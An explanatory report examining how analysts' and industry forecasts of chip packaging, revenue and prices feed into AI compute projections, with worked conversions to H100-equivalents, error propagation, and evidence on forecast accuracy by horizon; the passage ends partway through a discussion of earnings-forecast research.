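# How reliable financial analysts' forecasts are as inputs to AI compute projections

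## What analyst forecasts are and why AI forecasters use them

Financial analysts publish forecasts of what companies will earn, sell, spend and produce over the coming quarters and years. Most work at banks and brokers and write for investors who are deciding which shares to hold. People who project AI compute, the total computing power of the chips that train and run AI systems, also use these forecasts. They need to know how many AI chips factories will make and how much companies will spend on data centres. Manufacturers mostly don't disclose the chip numbers, so the projections use estimates that banks publish.

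### Sell-side analysts and the consensus

A sell-side analyst works for a bank or broker and publishes forecasts and recommendations for investors. *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, a guide from the US securities regulator, the SEC, distinguishes sell-side analysts from two other kinds. Buy-side analysts advise a single employer, such as a mutual fund or hedge fund, which seldom shares their forecasts with outsiders. Independent analysts typically work for firms with no underwriting business and often sell their reports by subscription. Compute projections that cite Morgan Stanley or HSBC are using sell-side forecasts.

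Brokers usually do not charge for their reports, according to the SEC guide. They recover the cost through commissions when clients trade, and often through investment banking for the companies their analysts cover, which gives analysts some reason to stay on good terms with those companies. The payment rules vary by country and have changed more than once. According to *Payment Optionality for Investment Research* (2024), from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, brokers historically bundled the cost of research into trading commissions. European rules called MiFID II then made fund managers pay for research separately, either from their own money or through a charge agreed with clients. Since August 2024 the UK has again allowed joint payments for research and trading, and Simmons & Simmons' *FCA rules on amendments to research payment rules for UK fund managers* describes a later extension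 to managers of pooled funds. Under all of these arrangements, investors are paying for help with shares rather than for a well-calibrated estimate of the world's computing power.

Data vendors collect and combine analysts' forecasts. The best-known collection is I/B/E/S, the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System, which belongs to the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG). According to LSEG's *Broker Estimates*, it covers more than 22,000 companies, with forecasts from over 18,000 analysts at about 950 firms and US data going back to 1976. *LSEG I/B/E/S via WRDS* (Ling, 2025) defines an estimate as one analyst's prediction of one measure for one company and one period, the consensus as the average of those estimates across analysts, and the "actual" as the value the company later reports. The vendor stores the actual beside the estimates so that users can compare them.

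Smith's *About Our Estimates Data* describes how Refinitiv, the database's previous owner, combined analysts' forecasts. Refinitiv computed both a mean and a median, and its staff reviewed any estimate more than 100 days old. Once analysts began revising their forecasts after a big event such as a profit warning, it dropped the older ones, except those from analysts who had already anticipated the event. It also left out estimates that used a different accounting basis from the majority. The resulting average might include thirty forecasts for a large company, or one or two for a small one. LSEG also sells a refined version, the SmartEstimate, which gives more weight to recent forecasts and to analysts with better records.

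This system works best for numbers that companies report. Ling's list of key measures includes revenue and capex (capital expenditure, which for the companies relevant here goes mostly to data centres and the equipment in them), but not chips shipped or wafers packaged. A compute forecaster who wants those quantities usually has only a handful of separate estimates that differ in age and definition, and has to reconcile them alone.

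### What compute projections need

An AI chip starts as a logic wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon that yields dozens of usable processor dies. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, makes most of the advanced ones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the processor. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package using a process called CoWoS, whose capacity the industry measures in wafers per month. The finished chips go into servers or racks in a data centre, and a common Nvidia rack holds 72 of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, assumes that the logic wafer is complete about ten weeks before the chip ships and that packaging starts about eight weeks before. Installation then takes more time. A forecast can cover any of these stages, so "2027 capacity" might refer to wafers, packages, chips, racks or megawatts.

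Epoch AI notes that logic wafers, HBM and CoWoS packaging have all been scarce since 2023, which makes capacity estimates attractive to forecasters. If packaging is the bottleneck, an estimate of packaging capacity gives an upper limit on the number of chips that can be made.

Companies at nearly every stage of the supply chain disclose little. Most chip designers do not reveal exact sales, and the company figures available to Epoch AI are mostly revenues. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter but only occasionally gives units. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million of the newer Blackwells, excluding China, but he was counting the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so the Blackwell total was 3 million chips. Amazon gave a total for its Trainium2 chip in February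 2026. Google does not disclose volumes for its AI chip, the TPU, and TSMC does not directly disclose its packaging capacity.

Epoch AI fills gaps in its data with outside estimates. It converts Nvidia's revenue into a number of chips by dividing it by an average selling price, which it pieces together from media reports and analysts. Its figures for Huawei combine third-party estimates. For CoWoS, it takes year-end benchmarks from industry analysts, such as 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and interpolates linearly between them. It also relies heavily on analyst and industry research to work out who owns the chips once they are sold.

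Better disclosure would solve only part of the problem, because company accounts don't cover the future years that compute projections are about, such as 2027 or 2030. For those years, AI forecasters can either extrapolate a trend or use a forecast from an analyst who talks to suppliers.

Since chips differ a great deal in power, a bare count says little about compute. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it by peak dense 8-bit operations per second, where 8-bit refers to the size of the numbers the chip works on:

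H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit rate of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit rate of the H100)

Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the rate of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the H100's rate, so a million of those count as roughly 670,000. The unit is based on paper specifications, and real performance can fall short of them. Using another number format can also change the ratios between chips, though usually not by much. In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for these totals, the top is about twice the bottom, even though designers have already sold the chips. Intervals for chips that do not yet exist should be wider.

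### Who supplies the missing numbers

Banks supply many of these estimates, more or less as a by-product of forecasting revenue. To forecast a chip designer's revenue, an analyst has to estimate units and prices, and does so partly through channel checks, which are inquiries among suppliers, assemblers and customers about things the company does not disclose. In February 2025, for instance, Morgan Stanley used the allocation of CoWoS wafers to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips and about 180,000 of the newer Trainium3 that year. Epoch AI cites that forecast, along with HSBC's estimate of $2.6 million for one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports a more recent Morgan Stanley view of how TSMC will divide its packaging between customers in 2027. The original notes go to the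 banks' clients, and most other people see the numbers in the trade press.

Industry research firms such as Gartner, IDC, TrendForce and Omdia sell market data and forecasts to businesses, and publish some headline figures in press releases. These firms also revise their forecasts, sometimes by a lot. In April, Gartner (2026) forecast that worldwide semiconductor revenue would exceed $1.3 trillion in 2026. In August, almost eight months into the year, Gartner (2026) raised its forecast to $1.6 trillion, roughly a fifth more.

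It can be hard to tell who made a forecast. TrendForce's research team wrote *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), a release on the CoWoS shortage. TrendForce also has a news desk, which operates independently of the research team and summarises other outlets. The news desk published *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), but the article's estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2026 comes from a Taiwanese newspaper, the Economic Daily News. Citing it as "TrendForce's estimate" credits the wrong forecaster. Some numbers have no identifiable forecaster. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes the figure in its title to "market chatter".

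The estimates also disagree. Epoch AI uses 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, based on two trade publications. Zeng (2026), of IDC, gave TSMC's target as 125,000. It is hard to say how much of the gap is real disagreement, because the reports do not always make clear whether a figure is a target, a year-end level or a peak.

Specialist firms go into more detail than either group. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* is a quarterly dataset covering more than 85 products from 22 vendors, with forecasts to 2030. For each product, SemiAnalysis estimates how much the supply chain could make from wafer starts, packaging bookings and memory build plans, separately tracks what ships, and reconciles the two. The dataset's buyers include chip suppliers and hyperscalers (the largest cloud and data-centre companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) as well as investors.

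Finally, company guidance is management's own statement of what it expects. Managers can see the order book, but they choose what to reveal. In May 2026 TSMC forecast that its CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. At 80% a year, capacity in 2027 would be about nineteen times the 2022 level, but an outsider needs an estimate of the 2022 level to convert that into wafers per month.

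The distinctions between these groups matter because most of the evidence on accuracy concerns earnings forecasts. Earnings per share is the most popular measure in I/B/E/S, which has decades of forecasts and an "actual" for nearly every one, so researchers have studied it heavily. Even *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell‐Side Financial Analysts* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2015), which surveyed 365 analysts about how they work, asked about the inputs to earnings forecasts and stock recommendations. Packaging estimates have no comparable record, and most have no "actual" to be checked against.

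A finding about earnings forecasts therefore applies to other forecasts only to the extent that its cause does. If earnings forecasts are less accurate over longer horizons because the distant future is harder to predict, the same should be true of forecasts from Gartner and SemiAnalysis. A bias that comes from wanting a company's banking business should not affect a firm that has no bank, though that firm may have other biases that nobody has measured.

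### Error, bias, dispersion and horizon

Suppose four analysts forecast in January that a chip designer will ship 4.8, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.2 million chips that year. The consensus is 5.0 million, but the company ships 7.0 million.

The forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, here −2.0 million. Dividing the outcome by the forecast is often handier, and here gives 1.4. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low.

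Dispersion is how far the analysts differ from one another. Here the highest and lowest forecasts are only 0.4 million apart, and the standard deviation is about 0.16 million. The miss is twelve times the standard deviation, and even the highest of the four forecasts was 1.8 million too low. A reader who took the spread of the forecasts as the range of likely outcomes would have been far too confident. Analysts who rely on the same suppliers' hints or the same mistaken assumption can agree closely on a number that is far from the outcome.

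The horizon is the time between the forecast and the outcome, here about a year. Suppose the same analysts raise their consensus to 6.6 million by October. The ratio is now 1.06, but most of the year's chips have already shipped, so the improvement is weak evidence of how accurate their forecast will be next January. A fair comparison of two forecasters therefore uses forecasts made at the same horizon.

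Bias is the average error over many forecasts, and it takes more than one year to see. Here are three years of January forecasts for the same company, in millions of chips:

| Year | Consensus | Outcome | Error | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 7.0 | −2.0 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 7.5 | +0.5 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 9.6 | −0.6 | 1.07 |

The bias is −0.7 million, so the forecasts were too low on average. But nearly all of it comes from the first year, and in the second year the forecast was too high.

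Now suppose the consensus for year 4 is 10 million. Adding 0.7 million would correct for the average past error, but that average is based on three observations, one of them very different from the others. Leaving the figure unchanged would ignore the only record available. Forecasters of AI compute face this choice with real estimates, usually with a shorter record and sometimes with none. They have to decide which way to adjust a bank's figure, by how much, and how much uncertainty to leave around the result.

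## How a bank estimate becomes a figure for computing power

There are two ways to turn an analyst's estimate into a quantity of compute. The packaging method multiplies the number of wafers that go through TSMC's CoWoS lines by the number of chips per wafer and the computing power per chip. The revenue method divides a chip designer's sales by a price.

### From channel checks to wafers

Analysts estimate CoWoS capacity by looking for signs of what TSMC needs first, which is a building with a cleanroom, then machines, then trained staff. Suppliers know something about each.

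KGI's *Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion*, a broker's note from March 2026, bases its forecast on factory space. TSMC had planned to use the second phase of a packaging plant called AP7 for a different process, but according to KGI's checks, it was now likely to give part of the space to CoWoS. KGI therefore raised its forecast of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2027 from 155,000 to 170,000 wafers a month.

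Analysts also use machine orders to estimate capacity. In October 2024 TechPowerUp relayed a report from MoneyDJ, a Taiwanese financial news service, that TSMC had already given equipment makers its requirements for 2026 and that their delivery schedules for 2025 were almost full. The report put capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025. Orders are good evidence that an expansion is coming, and roughly when, but weaker evidence of its size, because the analyst has to assume how many wafers each machine will process.

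Company remarks can then narrow the range. TechPowerUp's article also describes CoWoS capacity as doubling in both 2024 and 2025. Doubling a capacity of 35,000–40,000 gives 70,000–80,000, so the forecast of 80,000 was at the top of that range.

The analyst next divides the wafers among customers. KGI bases its split on supply, since customers want far more wafers than TSMC can make. It thought that Nvidia and Broadcom, which arranges production of Google's TPUs, could each get an additional 100,000 wafers in 2027. Together, those increases exceed the added capacity. An extra 15,000 wafers a month comes to only 180,000 over a full year, and KGI expected the expansion to arrive mainly in the second half. Either some of the 200,000 wafers come from other customers, or KGI is measuring the increase from a different baseline.

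Converting a wafer forecast into chips also depends on which wafers the analyst counted. According to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025), Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would need 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, of which TSMC would process about 510,000. Other packaging companies would have to process the remaining 85,000, so an estimate of TSMC's capacity would not include them. A few months earlier, Morgan Stanley had estimated that Nvidia's B200 chip would need 220,000 wafers in 2025. *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* (Shilov) presents those as wafers from TSMC's 4-nanometre-class process, which means logic wafers, so putting that number into a packaging formula would give a meaningless chip count.

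### Capacity is not output

Analysts usually quote capacity as a monthly rate at the end of a year. Output is what the lines process over the whole year. When capacity is growing fast, twelve times the year-end rate is much higher than the year's output.

The benchmarks that Epoch AI uses have midpoints of 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. If TSMC's capacity rose in a straight line between those dates, it averaged 53,750 wafers a month, or about 645,000 for the year. Multiplying the year-end figure by 12 gives 840,000, which overstates output by 30% because TSMC only reached that rate in December.

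If capacity grows in a straight line by a factor of *g* during the year, the shortcut overstates output by a factor of 2*g* ÷ (1 + *g*). The overstatement is 33% if capacity doubles and zero if it stays flat.

Averaging the two year-end figures assumes that capacity grows steadily through the year, so the result is also too high if most of the new capacity arrives in the second half, as KGI expects for 2027.

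TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines may also be running below capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 but only 83% in the second, after TSMC had expanded it. The remaining 17% is a mix of other customers' chips, idle machines and errors in the estimate, which Epoch AI cannot separate.

### From wafers to chips to computing power

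Once the forecaster has a number of wafers, the conversion to chips is short:

chips = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Epoch AI estimates the number of packages per wafer from their geometry. For each product, it lays out the processor dies and the 11-by-11-millimetre memory stacks and estimates the size of the interposer, the layer that connects them. It then works out how many interposers fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. Bigger packages mean fewer per wafer, so an analyst who uses the figure for a smaller, older chip will forecast too many of the new chips.

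Packaging yield is the share of packages that work. It is 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S, the older version of the process. CoWoS-L, which TSMC uses for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, started lower and improved through 2025. A failed package also destroys the die and memory inside it, so packaging yield appears again in the formula for logic wafers:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

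Here "dies per wafer" allows for chips that need more than one die. Die yields on advanced processes are typically 50% to 85%, and larger dies have lower yields.

SemiMedia reports that Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2026 converted Nvidia's wafers into 5.4 million chips. That is 10.6 chips per wafer if they all come from TSMC's 510,000 wafers, or 9.1 if they come from the full 595,000. Anyone who applies the ratio to another forecast needs to know which wafer count the bank used, because the choice changes the result by 17%.

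The last step is to convert the chips into H100-equivalents, using the H100's peak rate of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's GB200, a common form of Blackwell, at 2.53 H100-equivalents. If all 5.4 million chips were GB200s, they would provide 13.7 million H100-equivalents. But TSMC's share of the wafers was mainly for Rubin, the faster generation after Blackwell, so the total depends heavily on how many Rubins Nvidia makes, even when the number of wafers hardly changes. For example, in March 2026 KGI cut Rubin's share of Nvidia's CoWoS allocation for the year from over half to under half, because problems at SK Hynix could delay a new type of memory by about three months.

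Real revisions have been as lopsided. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about which generations of TPU Google had been buying, which raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and its estimate of their computing power by 36%. The product mix also changes quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs grew by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average TPU shipped became about 20% more powerful in three months.

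Packaging capacity sets only an upper limit on the number of chips, because every chip also needs memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers took 97% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in the last quarter of 2025 and 84% of CoWoS packaging capacity. Memory was probably the tighter limit by then, so a forecaster who assumed that every CoWoS wafer would become AI chips would have counted some chips for which there was no memory.

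Epoch AI warns that chips also differ in memory and software, and that converting them to H100-equivalents is most accurate for training models. The choice of unit can matter a great deal for running models. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year on an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times.

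### From revenue to chips

The revenue route avoids the factory altogether:

chips of one type = segment revenue × that type's share of revenue ÷ its average selling price

In the quarter that ended in April 2025, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, a chip for the Chinese market, which was about 13% of its computing revenue. Total computing revenue was therefore around $35 billion. Nvidia said that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of it, which leaves about $24 billion of Blackwell hardware after a small deduction for software and cloud services. Dividing that by Epoch AI's price range for a GB200, $33,000 to $42,000, gives between 570,000 and 730,000 chips.

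Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the price, and the price estimates come largely from analysts. HSBC's estimate for a 72-chip rack works out at $36,000 per chip, and SemiAnalysis's at $44,000 to $49,000. Some of the money for a rack goes to Nvidia's networking business and to other companies that assemble servers, so Epoch AI adjusts downwards. It settles on $35,000 to $40,000 and then applies what it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening", which is probably better than keeping the narrow range.

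The estimate for Google takes more steps because Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom. For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI started from Broadcom's guidance of $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue for a fiscal quarter. Broadcom expected about 40% of that to be networking equipment, which leaves $6.42 billion for custom processors. Epoch AI assumed that Google accounted for 85% of that, or $5.46 billion, and divided by estimated prices to get 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% interval from 261,000 to 628,000. The top of the interval is 2.4 times the bottom, even though the calculation starts from the supplier's own guidance.

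Nobody publishes the price of a TPU. Epoch AI estimates what one costs to make and then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

For a given revenue, a higher chip price means fewer chips, and the price depends on the assumed profit margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,000 at a 50% margin, $2,500 at 60% and about $2,860 at 65%, so raising the margin from 50% to 65% raises the price by 43%. The bank UBS estimated a margin of 55%, while Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50%. Direct price estimates differ by a similar amount. One research firm put the TPUv7 at $8,000 and Epoch AI put it at $12,000. At the lower price, the same revenue implies 50% more chips.

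### Where analysts' figures enter Epoch AI's models

Two Epoch AI models use these conversions. The chip-sales model estimates how many AI chips each designer has sold, mostly from revenue. The chip-components model uses those sales to calculate how much logic, packaging and memory the chips required, then compares the results with estimates of total supply. For packaging, it reverses the formula above to convert chips into wafers.

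Both models are Monte Carlo simulations. They repeatedly draw a value for each uncertain input and recalculate the answer, then give the median and a 90% interval of the results. The table shows where the inputs come from.

| Estimate | From analysts and the press | From companies |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | Prices of chips and racks | Quarterly computing revenue, remarks on product mix, occasional unit totals |
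| AMD chips | Prices | Data-centre revenue, and AI chip revenue of over $5 billion in 2024 |
| Google TPUs | Broadcom's margin, Google's share of its custom chips, product mix | Broadcom's AI revenue and the rough share from custom chips |
| Amazon Trainium2 | How deliveries were spread over time | Total of 1.4 million chips |
| Huawei chips | Number of chips | None used |
| Cambricon chips (China) | Cross-checks | Units made and sold |
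| CoWoS supply | Year-end capacity | None used |
| HBM supply | Suppliers' market shares | Micron's estimate of the market, remarks on revenue from Micron and SK Hynix |

The components model estimates the number of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's reported revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. It then scales that number up to include other manufacturers, based on the analysts' view that TSMC has about 90% of advanced capacity.

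A company disclosure can completely replace an analyst's figure. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips mainly from the size of its data centres. It cited Morgan Stanley's CoWoS-based forecast, which it gave as 1.1 to 1.4 million for 2025, as a reason to doubt much higher totals. In March 2026 Epoch AI switched to Amazon's own total, which cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million.

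Nvidia's disclosure constrains estimates of how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI found a bug that had made its prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. Fixing it pushed the number of H100s and H200s above what Nvidia had apparently disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total barely changed. An analyst's mistake about the price of those chips therefore no longer affects the estimate much. Such a mistake matters more for chips sold since the last disclosure, and most for chips that Nvidia hasn't made yet.

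For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of Huawei's 910B chips and 653,000 of the newer 910C, while the research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. Epoch AI used roughly 200,000 and 600,000, closer to SemiAnalysis's figures, because SemiAnalysis gives much more detail and specialises in semiconductors. Epoch AI converted these chip counts to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Part of that conversion is a guess, because Huawei has not published an 8-bit rate for the 910C and Epoch AI assumes it is double the 16-bit rate.

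At the same conversion rates, Bernstein's chip estimate comes to about 390,000 H100-equivalents, below the bottom of the interval. The two firms' totals differ by 15% in chips and by more than 40% in computing power. Epoch AI may well be right to prefer SemiAnalysis, but the interval is too narrow for anyone less sure of that choice, because it excludes the main rival estimate.

The components model allows a rare comparison of the two routes, because it converts chip sales into wafers, which banks estimate directly. For Nvidia in 2024, Epoch AI estimates 187,000 CoWoS wafers and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For AMD in 2025, the estimates are 55,000 and 52,000. For Google in 2025, they are further apart, at 81,000 and 96,000. However, JP Morgan counts wafers for Broadcom, which may include chips for Meta and others, and it does not publish its method. The close matches are encouraging, but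 Epoch AI and JP Morgan may have relied on some of the same industry sources.

The figures also depend on Epoch AI's assumptions. In a shorter account of its components model, Epoch AI assumes that logic is produced 16 weeks before shipment, rather than the 10 weeks in its longer methodology, and treats unfinished inventory differently. It estimates that the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and about 12% of advanced logic in 2025, compared with 87% and 10% in the longer methodology.

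### From packaging to electricity

Alex de Vries-Gao's 2025 paper in the journal *Joule* estimates electricity demand by taking estimates of CoWoS packaging capacity, working out how many AI chips TSMC could package, and multiplying by the power each chip draws. Dux writes in *Measuring AI's power appetite 'bottom-up'* that researchers must rely on this kind of indirect method while disclosure is so limited. De Vries-Gao calls the analysis "a starting point for further investigation in an otherwise opaque industry".

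Any error in the number of wafers carries over into a forecast of electrical power, but errors in the mix of chips affect that forecast much less than they affect a forecast of computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, an installed H100 accounts for about 1,450 watts of computing equipment and a GB200 for about 2,090. A million GB200s would therefore need about 2.1 gigawatts, before cooling and other overheads. A GB200 needs 1.4 times as much electrical power as an H100 but provides 2.5 times as much computing power.

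When a company discloses its power use, a forecaster can work backward from that figure to estimate its compute, without a bank's estimate of packaging. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gave 1.64 million.

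### Chips made, delivered and running

Epoch AI estimates that chips ship about eight weeks after packaging, with a range of six to ten weeks. For Nvidia's chips, it then assumes between half a quarter and two quarters from sale to operation, with a middle value of about one quarter. Getting from the packaging line to a working data centre therefore takes around five months, and anywhere from three to eight months is plausible.

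The five-month lag between packaging and use matters because the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the chips entering packaging now have about 45% more computing power in total than the chips now starting work, which entered packaging five months ago. Treating this month's packaging as this month's new compute would therefore overstate new compute by about 45%.

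The lag also changes the earlier calculation for 2025. Chips that shipped during the calendar year entered packaging between about November 2024 and early November 2025, when capacity was lower. The same benchmarks give about 585,000 wafers for that window, compared with 645,000 for the calendar year. Epoch AI's own range is 580,000 to 625,000. Using 840,000 wafers to estimate chips delivered in 2025 would give a result more than 40% too high.

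Some chips have been packaged but not yet sold. When the US restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, the company wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory, which Epoch AI converts to 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year. The packaging route counts these chips but the revenue route doesn't, so the two estimates can differ even when every input is right. Epoch AI adds the unsold chips back when it estimates how much packaging Nvidia used.

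Cambricon also made more chips than it sold in 2025, reporting 127,673 made and 117,436 sold. Accounting dates add another complication for Nvidia. Epoch AI noted in late 2026 that Nvidia had recently started shipping Rubin chips but had recognised no revenue from them in its accounts up to July.

Delivered chips are also easy to confuse with running ones. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on. Amazon said its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or running. Epoch AI suggests that this ambiguity, together with uncertainty about the exact date, might add an error of around 10%. Its sales figures do not subtract retired chips, so the cumulative total sold will gradually rise above the number in use, though probably not by much while most chips are so new.

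### How the errors combine

Every multiplication adds uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster has estimates of wafers, chips per wafer and computing power per chip, with standard errors of 20%, 15% and 10%. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the combined error is approximately the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.27

The resulting figure for computing power is uncertain by about 27%. Because the figure is calculated by multiplication, this corresponds to a 90% interval that runs from the figure divided by roughly 1.55 to the figure multiplied by roughly 1.55. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for chips already sold are about as wide.

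The largest error, the 20% error in the number of wafers, contributes most to the total. Halving it would bring the total down from 27% to 21%, while eliminating the 10% error altogether would only bring it down to 25%. A forecaster with limited time should therefore work on the wafer estimate first.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is often doubtful. An analyst who is optimistic about TSMC's expansion may also be optimistic about its yields, which would put both errors in the same direction. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the combined error rises to 37%, and the 90% interval widens to a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. If all three errors are perfectly correlated, they add up to 45%.

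In the shorter account of its components model, Epoch AI draws each input independently, so the model's intervals will be too narrow if the sources share mistakes. Epoch AI does allow for shared mistakes when it estimates how much compute Anthropic uses. There it assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the company's reported cloud spending figures for 2024 and 2025, which both come from the same news outlet.

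In the revenue route, correlated errors can cancel because the formula divides revenue by price. If the revenue figure mistakenly includes servers as well as chips, dividing it by a price that also includes the server still gives the right number of chips.

None of this applies to the 30% error from multiplying year-end capacity by 12. That error always makes the forecast too high when capacity is growing, so the forecaster should correct it before estimating the remaining uncertainty, rather than widen the interval to cover it.

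## How accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead

The same formulas convert wafers or revenue into computing power whether the projection is for next quarter or for 2029, but the forecasts that go into them are less accurate further ahead. Most of the evidence on how accuracy changes with distance comes from forecasts of earnings per share, which is a company's profit divided by its number of shares. Profit is less closely related to the number of chips than revenue is, so the results need some adjustment before a compute forecaster can use them.

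### Earnings forecasts up to a year ahead

Guedj and Bouchaud (2004), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, compared consensus forecasts with reported annual earnings between 1987 and 2004. Their data, from I/B/E/S, covered 1,663 companies in the US, 445 in the EU, 402 in Japan and 302 in the UK. A year before companies announced their earnings, the forecasts were too high by about 60% on average. One month before, they were still too high by about 10%.

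The bias was large in the early 1990s, almost disappeared between 1993 and 1995, and grew again during the internet bubble. By 2003 it was small for forecasts three months ahead, though still noticeable at six months. It was also smaller for large companies, which is mildly reassuring for anyone using forecasts for Nvidia or Microsoft.

Individual misses were much larger than the average one. Guedj and Bouchaud found a root-mean-square error of 100% to 200% of earnings, even just before the earnings announcement. The ordinary forecast was probably much better than that, because a root mean square gives a lot of weight to the biggest misses, and a small miss is a huge percentage of earnings when a company earns almost nothing.

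They also tested a no-change forecast, which assumes that next year's earnings will equal last year's. Eleven months ahead, its errors were about as large as the analysts', and it was less biased. On this evidence, any advantage analysts gained from studying the company disappeared when they forecast about a year ahead.

### Analysts against simple rules

Later studies report better results for analysts at one year, but not much better beyond that. *A Re-Examination of Analysts' Superiority Over Time-Series Forecasts of Annual Earnings* (Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues, 2012) found that no-change forecasts were more accurate than analysts' forecasts over longer horizons, for smaller or younger companies, and when analysts predicted large changes.

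A 2010 draft of the same paper gives results for each month of the horizon, using I/B/E/S consensus forecasts from 1983 to 2008. Its one-year comparison covers 10,919 companies and measures how much smaller the analysts' error was than the error from assuming no change in earnings, as a percentage of the share price. The analysts' error was smaller by 2.82% of the share price in the month of the announcement, but by only 0.35% eleven months before. For a share priced at 20 times earnings, those differences equal 56% and 7% of a year's earnings.

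For forecasts of the following year's earnings, analysts were barely more accurate than a no-change forecast at 21 months ahead, and at 23 months the no-change forecast was more accurate by 0.14% of the share price. Few analysts forecast earnings three years ahead directly, so Bradshaw and colleagues mostly built three-year forecasts by applying the analysts' long-term growth rate to their two-year forecast. At 35 months, the no-change forecast was more accurate than these by 0.41% of the share price, but analysts' explicit three-year forecasts were more accurate than no-change by 0.20%.

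Both methods did poorly 35 months ahead. Almost 32% of the analysts' forecasts and 26% of the no-change forecasts missed by more than the company's entire reported earnings.

De Silva and Thesmar (2024), in *Noise in Expectations*, also found that analysts do better than statistical forecasts in the short run and worse in the long run. The detailed figures below come from their 2021 working paper, which covered non-financial US companies that reported between 1990 and 2020. It counted only analyst forecasts made within 45 days of the previous annual results. The statistical models used company accounts and share-price data that were public at the time. The working paper gives squared errors relative to squared earnings. The table shows the square roots of those ratios, so 33% means a typical error of about a third of typical earnings.

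| Horizon | Analysts | No change | Best statistical model | Best model that also used analysts' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 33% | 45% | 39% | 31% |
| Two years | 61% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
| Three years | 65% | 59% | 50% | 49% |

At one year, analysts were more accurate than every other method except a model that included their own forecasts. At two years, they were slightly less accurate than a forecast of no change and clearly less accurate than the models. The three-year sample is less than a quarter the size of the one-year sample, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but each row covers the same companies for every method.

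The tie that Guedj and Bouchaud found at one year looks too pessimistic, since analysts did better in both later studies. The 45-day rule, which removes stale forecasts, could account for some of the difference. The studies' results differ more for explicit three-year forecasts. One likely reason is that de Silva and Thesmar squared the errors, which gives occasional enormous misses more weight than they get from the absolute errors used in the 2010 draft.

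In *An Evaluation of Financial Analysts and Naïve Methods in Forecasting Long-Term Earnings*, Lacina, Lee and Xu (2011) found that analysts' earnings forecasts for the fourth and fifth years ahead were no more accurate than assuming earnings would not change.

De Silva and Thesmar explain the pattern by splitting the gap between analysts and a statistical model into three parts:

analysts' squared error − model's squared error = predictable error + noise − information advantage

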